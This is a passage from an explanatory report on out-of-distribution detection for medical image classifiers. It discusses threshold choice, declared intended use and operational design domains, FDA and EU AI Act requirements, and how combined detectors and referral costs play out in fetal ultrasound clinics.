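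How well a threshold works also depends on the quantity it is chosen to maximise. When Dang and colleagues maximised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, the resulting monitor rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments. They recommend maximising the geometric mean of recall and specificity (the share of correct answers that the monitor accepts), which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. In the opening example, the scanner detector has a recall of 40/120 and a specificity of 720/880, so its geometric mean is 0.52. The better score has a recall of 90/120 and a specificity of 770/880, so its mean is 0.81. Thresholds that maximised this mean also balanced the two kinds of mistake better than thresholds set by the common rule of accepting 95% of correct answers.

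A clinic can also ask for a statistical guarantee on the error rate among accepted images. Gogulapati counted these errors in a labelled sample, then computed an upper limit on the true error rate. Because the experiment considered 315 candidate rules at once, guaranteeing an error rate below 5% took at least 171 accepted images, even with no errors among them. With 250 labelled images, no rule based on feature distance met this standard. With 1,000, a rule based on entropy did, and it accepted 85% of the test images, with an error rate of 2% among those accepted.

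A guaranteed maximum error rate holds only if future images come from the same population as the labelled sample. Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds for a maximum error rate of 15%. The thresholds worked on new images of a familiar kind but began to fail when the images were corrupted.

The classifier's own thresholds can fail in the same way. One of the networks in the chest X-ray study found 42% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH, but only 0.8% at Stanford with the same threshold. At Stanford, it still tended to rank X-rays with oedema above those without it (AUROC 0.83). Chapagai and colleagues recommend adjusting thresholds on a local labelled sample before use.

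### When a shift is a good proxy for an error

In the opening example, the value of the scanner detector depends on how often the classifier is wrong on images from the new scanner. Every row of the table has the same 800 familiar images with 80 errors, and only the error rate on the 200 new images changes. In every row, a perfect detector rejects all the new images.

| Error rate on new images | Overall error rate without refusals | Error rate after refusals | Share of all errors caught | Refused answers that were correct |
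|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 180 |
| 20% | 12% | 10% | 33% | 160 |
| 50% | 18% | 10% | 56% | 100 |
| 100% | 28% | 10% | 71% | 0 |

Even with a perfect detector, the error rate after refusals is the classifier's error rate on familiar images. Detecting a shift is therefore a fair proxy for preventing errors only near the extreme that Averly and Chao described, where the classifier is wrong on shifted images and right on familiar ones. The classifier is wrong on new classes by definition. *MARVEL* takes half of its test images from unseen classes, so a model's error rate must rise once it answers on more than half of the test images.

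At a new hospital, a network can miss more findings even though the findings it does report are no less reliable. In the chest X-ray study, 64% of the findings that one network reported at the NIH were false, compared with 47% at Stanford and 57% in Hanoi, the two new hospitals. Part of this difference may come from mistakes in the NIH labels, which a program extracted from written reports. A detector that flagged every image from the new hospitals would have rejected the findings that were more likely to be right. But it would have been useful for oedema, because it would have sent the Stanford patients whose oedema the network missed to a radiologist.

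If the classifier's confidence falls when it makes mistakes on shifted images, a threshold on confidence catches those errors and keeps more of the correct answers than flagging shifted images does. If the classifier stays confident, as it can with malignant lesions that look benign, a separate detector may be the only automatic way to catch the errors, but it works only if the images look unfamiliar in some other way.

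Anthony and Kamnitsas give a reason to detect shifts even when the classifier's answers are right. They edited the rulers and annotations out of 478 images and ran the classifiers again. Some of the original answers had been right only because of a ruler or annotation, and filtering by softmax confidence increased their share of the answers on OOD images. These answers count as correct in an error measure, but they could become errors at a hospital where doctors place rulers beside different kinds of lesion.

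They therefore suggest filtering first by Mahalanobis distance and then by softmax confidence. In their tests, the remaining answers were more accurate and fewer of them depended on the marks, but the classifier refused more images than with either filter alone.

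## How a deployment setting should fix the definition and the task

Filtering images twice, as Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest, works well if a radiologist is available to read the images the classifier rejects. In a clinic without one, every additional rejection leaves a patient with no answer. The right definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) therefore depends partly on how the clinic uses the classifier.

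One proposal is to derive the definition from the use that the manufacturer declares for the device: its patients, equipment, views and operators, and what happens after a flag. An image is then in-distribution (ID) if it meets the declared conditions and the developers have tested the model on images of that kind. For the fetal plane classifier, the declaration might include these conditions:

| Declared condition | Example outside it | Where the difference shows |
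|---|---|---|
| One fetus, second or third trimester | A scan of twins | Patient's record |
| Three named scanner models | A cheaper scanner | File header |
| Trained sonographers | A trainee working alone | Staff login |
| Four standard planes | The cervix, or a tilted view of the head | Image |
| Sharp enough to measure | A badly blurred thorax | Image |

Only the last two conditions require a detector that analyses the image. Anthony and colleagues make the same distinction in their study of ink on skin photographs. Metadata can reveal a new device or hospital. For example, software can spot a new scanner by comparing the model name in the file header with a list of known models. Ink isn't recorded in the metadata, so only an image-based method can find it.

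In the fetal ultrasound experiment, the scanner classifiers were the best at recognising images from new sources, but a correct header would identify a new scanner without error. A learned detector is more useful if the header is missing or wrong, or if a familiar machine starts to produce worse images, for example from a damaged probe. The experiment did not test that last case.

### Operational design domains

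Engineers of self-driving cars call the conditions in which a system should work its operational design domain (ODD). The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, has adapted the term for AI components in aircraft. Dario and colleagues define the ODD of their runway detector by four conditions:

- the runway has distinctive markings;
- the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway;
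- the whole runway is visible in the image;
- it is daytime and the weather is clear.

The approach cone is a set of numerical limits. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, and its sideways angle to the runway can be at most 4 degrees.

An operational design domain (ODD) matters for safety because engineers can support their claims about a system only for the conditions they have considered. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* uses the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. Rare European signs are inside, but the training images may include too few of them. The model may also have failed to learn other European signs because of how the developers trained it. The review uses "OOD detection" for methods that deal with any of these problems.

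Dario and colleagues use a separate monitor for each problem. An ODD monitor checks the declared conditions, usually with written rules that engineers can verify. An OOD monitor checks for inputs that meet those conditions but differ from the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the model's features or output for signs of error. In fetal ultrasound, the ODD monitor would handle a scan of twins. If the declaration sets no limit on the mother's weight, the OOD monitor would handle an image from a woman much heavier than any in the training set. The out-of-model-scope monitor would handle the familiar femur labelled "abdomen". Valentin and colleagues describe a related division in EASA's guidance, under which developers should monitor a model's input, output and internal representation of the situation.

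Separating the problems is useful because they have different remedies. A clinic that scans twins needs another device, while better training data could help with scans of heavier women.

Medical manufacturers likewise declare an intended use, and their evidence of safety applies only to that use. Medical developers could also check their training data as Dario and colleagues did. They found that only 64% of their 12,212 images met the limits of the approach cone, and removed the rest before training.

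But an aircraft has instruments that measure its position without the camera, so a monitor can check the cone without interpreting the image. An ultrasound clinic has no independent measurement of the view, which is what the classifier is meant to determine. Even in the runway experiment, the ODD monitor checked only the cone because the dataset had no weather information, so artificial fog did not affect the monitor's output, just as blur does not affect the scanner name in a file header.

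### Testing a detector on a hospital's own data

A declared use also helps a hospital to find test cases. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, propose tests based on inclusion and exclusion criteria, the rules by which researchers select patients for a dataset. The patients they exclude are real examples of people the model is not for. The tests cover three groups:

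- patients excluded for a fixed characteristic, such as age;
- patients excluded for something that may change, such as being on a ventilator;
- patients with a new disease, or one that is rare in the training data.

If a group has too few excluded patients, the researchers withhold similar patients from the training data, retrain the detector and test it on the withheld patients.

Zadorozhny and colleagues tested six detectors on tables of measurements from an intensive care unit in Amsterdam, where a model predicts whether patients will die or return to intensive care after discharge. The ID data came from each patient's last day in the unit. Patients further from discharge differ more from that group, so their uncertainty scores should be higher. Five of the six detectors showed this pattern. The best was a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how densely the training data cluster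 around a record. It recognised patients four to five days from discharge almost perfectly, and its AUROC for COVID-19 patients was above 0.9.

A similar test would suit fetal ultrasound. An operator could tilt the probe away from a standard plane in steps, and the developers could check whether the score rises with the tilt. Other good test cases would be the images that the expert in Spain rejected as cropped or unsuitable, which Burgos-Artizzu and colleagues left out of their collection.

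The guidelines include checks on how the detector behaves in use. Developers should look at the scores for each class separately, because the detector may flag members of a class that was rare in training as unfamiliar. Clinicians should also see which measurements made a record look unusual, so they can judge whether the explanation makes medical sense. Zadorozhny and colleagues identify these measurements with SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a score. For an ultrasound detector, a heat map could show whether it responded to the anatomy or to the manufacturer's logo. Speed also matters if an operator is waiting for the result. Two of the simpler detectors were almost 30 times faster than the others at both scoring a patient and explaining the score.

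Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend density methods over a classifier's own uncertainty, because classifiers can be confident about data unlike anything in training. That is a good reason when the aim is to recognise ineligible patients, which is what they tested. The recommendation is less well supported when the aim is to catch wrong predictions. They did not test this, and in the medical image studies of Bungert and colleagues, no alternative consistently beat softmax confidence at it.

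### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out most of its expectations for AI devices in guidance documents. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

The guidance closest to this subject is an FDA draft from January 2025 on managing AI-enabled devices over their whole life. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) says it covers the design, deployment and maintenance of a device, as well as the contents of an application to sell it. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* adds that the FDA encourages developers to validate performance across representative populations and to monitor devices after sale for problems such as drift. The FDA put finishing the draft on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical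 robots next year* that on October 1, 2026 the agency made the guidance a top priority for the next 12 months.

The current version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is final guidance. Such a plan describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make to a device and how it will assess them. A manufacturer that expects its classifier to receive images from new scanners could use one to describe in advance how it would retrain and test the model.

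A declared boundary is harder to write for generative AI, which may accept almost any question or image. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA acknowledges that testing methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI devices, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). The FDA is asking for comments on the paper, which sets no requirements.

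The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk medical devices do not apply yet. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. A recital, which explains the law without adding duties, mentions mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it encounters anomalies or operates outside set boundaries. An OOD detector is one such mechanism, but the Act does not require one or define what counts as unfamiliar. The Act also requires manufacturers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring those systems after sale.

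The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements for products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028. The previous date was August 2, 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The European Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027.

A device model already on sale before the 2028 date can generally stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. If retraining for a new scanner counts as a significant change, manufacturers will have a reason to delay retraining.

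For now, then, neither jurisdiction tells a manufacturer which ID-OOD criterion to use.

### Three settings compared

Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a detector by its OOD detection performance if the system monitors incoming data and signals when the model needs retraining. If the system handles confident cases automatically and refers the rest to clinicians, they recommend choosing the detector by its performance on abstained prediction, since both the errors and the clinicians' workload matter. They give no advice on a third use, in which software checks an image while the patient is still on the couch. The table extends their advice to all three uses, with the fetal plane classifier as the example.

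| | Monitoring a data stream | Referring uncertain cases | Refusing invalid images at capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as OOD | A source or quality change beyond a stated tolerance | Images that the classifier gets wrong, or that fall outside the declared use | Images that show no declared view or are too poor to use |
| Base task | Scanner | Plane | Plane, with extra classes for "other" and "cannot be assessed" |
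| Measure of success | Delay before a true alarm, at a fixed rate of false ones | Errors among answered images, at a workload clinicians can manage | Share of invalid images caught, at a fixed share of valid ones refused |
| Cost of a false alarm | An unnecessary investigation | A few minutes of a clinician's time | A repeated image |
| Cost of a miss | Errors affecting many patients before anyone notices | A wrong label in one patient's record | A patient who leaves without a usable image |

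For monitoring, the AUROC on single images can make a detector look less useful than it is. Suppose that images from a new scanner score 0.36 standard deviations higher on average than familiar ones. With normally distributed scores, the AUROC is only 0.60. If the clinic averages the scores of 100 images a day, random variation shrinks by a factor of ten, and the average for a day on the new scanner exceeds that for a familiar day 99% of the time. The 99% figure is somewhat optimistic, because images of the same woman resemble one another and so are not independent. A busy clinic may still not need the best single-image detector, and the control charts that Zamzmi and colleagues adapted can turn a weak daily signal into an alarm.

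For referral, the costs determine the threshold. Let p be the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong, M the cost of a wrong answer and R the cost of a clinician's look at the image. Answering costs pM on average and referring costs R, so the system should refer the image if

p > R/M.

For known skin conditions, Guha Roy and Ren set the penalty for a referral (R) at 0.5 and for a mistake (M) at 1, so a system should refer only the images it is more likely than not to get wrong. If a wrong plane label is 20 times as bad as a referral, the system should refer any image with more than a 5% chance of error. It would then accept a thorax image labelled "thorax" with 97% probability and refer a femur image labelled "abdomen" with 45% probability. This rule assumes that clinicians are always right and that the probabilities are accurate, but the probabilities are often inaccurate on shifted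 images.

A detector's value at the point of capture depends heavily on how often operators submit invalid images. Suppose a detector catches 95% of invalid images and wrongly refuses 5% of valid ones. If half of 1,000 images are invalid, it refuses 500 images, 475 of them correctly. If only 20 are invalid, it refuses 68, 19 of them correctly. Nearly half of the images in the Spanish collection show none of the four planes, but that share would be much lower if the software checked only images that an operator was about to save as a standard plane. Operators who see mostly unjustified refusals may start to ignore them.

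The evidence for the base tasks in the table comes only from the fetal ultrasound experiment. It is weakest for image capture, because nobody has compared base tasks on badly aimed views of the right body part, which are probably the most common problem.

### Five images from a cheaper scanner

Suppose a clinic starts using the plane classifier with a cheaper scanner than those in the declaration. It can expect to see these five images, among others. "Flag" means an engineer (monitoring) or a clinician (referral) looks into the image. "Refuse" means the software does not accept the image as a standard plane and tells the operator why.

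| Image from the new scanner | Monitoring, first day | Monitoring, after local testing | Referral | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grainy thorax, correctly labelled with high confidence | Flag | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Abdomen too blurred to measure | Flag | Flag | Flag | Refuse |
| Mother's cervix | Flag | Accept | Flag | Refuse |
| Head seen at the wrong angle | Flag | Accept | Flag | Refuse |
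| Clear femur labelled "abdomen" with low confidence | Flag | Accept | Flag | Accept |

On the first day, the monitor flags every image because each header lists an unknown scanner, so a single alarm for the whole set is enough. The clinic can then have specialists label a few hundred local images and measure the classifier's accuracy on them. If the accuracy is acceptable, the manufacturer can add the scanner to the declaration, which makes its ordinary images in-distribution. From then on, the monitor checks for later changes in image quality, such as an increase in blurred images.

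The referral column assumes that the classifier's test results were good enough for the clinic to use it. Until the results are that good, the clinic should refer even the grainy thorax image, since nobody knows whether the classifier's high-confidence answers are correct for images from this scanner.

The femur image passes the capture check because nothing is wrong with it. Retaking it would waste time and might produce the same wrong label. Operators often image the cervix on purpose, so the software should not give it a plane label or ask for another attempt. An operator could not tell from a single "out-of-distribution" warning which of these situations had occurred.

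### Running two detectors together

A scanner-based and a plane-based detector have different strengths, so a clinic might run both and flag an image if either score is too high. If each detector falsely flags 5% of familiar images, together they falsely flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. If the false alarms are independent, the rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

The clinic could keep the total false-alarm rate at or below 5% by limiting each detector to 2.5%, but each would then miss more shifted images. For a shift that raises normally distributed scores by 3 standard deviations, each detector would catch 85% of shifted images instead of 91%. Flagging an image only if both detectors agree would reduce false alarms further, but it would miss images that raise only one score, as an unfamiliar plane from a familiar scanner may.

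The runway experiment shows how this works with real monitors. The first two numerical columns give shares of all 2,212 ordinary test images. The last column, calculated from the published results, gives the error rate among the images the system still accepts.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Error rate after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
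| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and out-of-model-scope | 7.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the number of errors they catch together is close to the sum of what each catches alone. But a monitor that rejected images at random would also catch additional errors. The last column shows that adding the OOD monitor to the other two raised the share of rejected images from 28% to 41% without making the accepted answers any more reliable. On these ordinary images, the OOD monitor did little better than random rejection, although it was much more useful on degraded ones.

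The table slightly understates the ODD monitor's performance. It counts every rejected correct answer as a loss, even when the aircraft was outside the declared approach cone, where the designers do not want the system to answer.

A clinic can limit the burden of false alarms by sending different alarms to different people. If a scanner alarm goes to an engineer and doesn't delay the image, it adds nothing to the clinicians' workload. Patients are affected by false alarms from both detectors only if both can withhold an answer.

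### Writing the boundary down

One objection to the whole proposal is that manufacturers declare uses in words, which do not map neatly onto images. A phrase such as "standard plane of adequate quality" leaves open how much tilt or blur is acceptable, and two sonographers may disagree about the same image. Dario and colleagues similarly note that, for aircraft, the limits of an ODD do not always match boundaries in the image data. They add that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot write a full specification.

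Manufacturers can reduce the problem by adding example images to the declaration. Several specialists could judge a set of borderline images, and the manufacturer could publish the set with their verdicts. "Adequate quality" might then mean that most of the specialists could take the required measurement from the image. The set would show users where specialists disagree and give developers images for testing a detector, though disagreement near the boundary would remain. Blur is also convenient because developers can add it to good images in measured steps.

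A more serious objection is that a narrow declaration can exclude the patients with the least access to specialists. In the experiment by Wong and colleagues, detectors recognised the African images as OOD more easily than the Spanish ones. A detector that withheld answers on such images would therefore do so most often in clinics where a second opinion is hardest to get. The values in the referral rule change too. If the nearest specialist is a day's journey away, R is much larger than a few minutes of a clinician's time.

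Exclusion criteria can have the same effect within a hospital. Zadorozhny and colleagues list race and age as examples of fixed characteristics for their tests. If researchers left an ethnic group out of the training data, a detector that passed the test would reliably flag members of that group. The flag is a useful warning that nobody has tested the model on them, but if the hospital withholds the model's answers for flagged patients, these patients also lose the benefit of the device.

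Supporters of a declared use can reply that the evidence is lacking with or without the boundary. Without the boundary, these patients would get answers of unknown accuracy, and the plane classifiers were least accurate on the African images. It is better to widen the declaration by testing and retraining the model where people need it. Sendra-Balcells and colleagues showed that a few local images can make a large difference.

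Until that happens, the declaration can specify a different response to a flag in clinics without specialists. The software could show the label with a warning and prompt the operator to repeat the image. Whether this is safer than withholding the label depends on how well the operator can name the plane unaided, so the manufacturer would have to test the operator and the software together.
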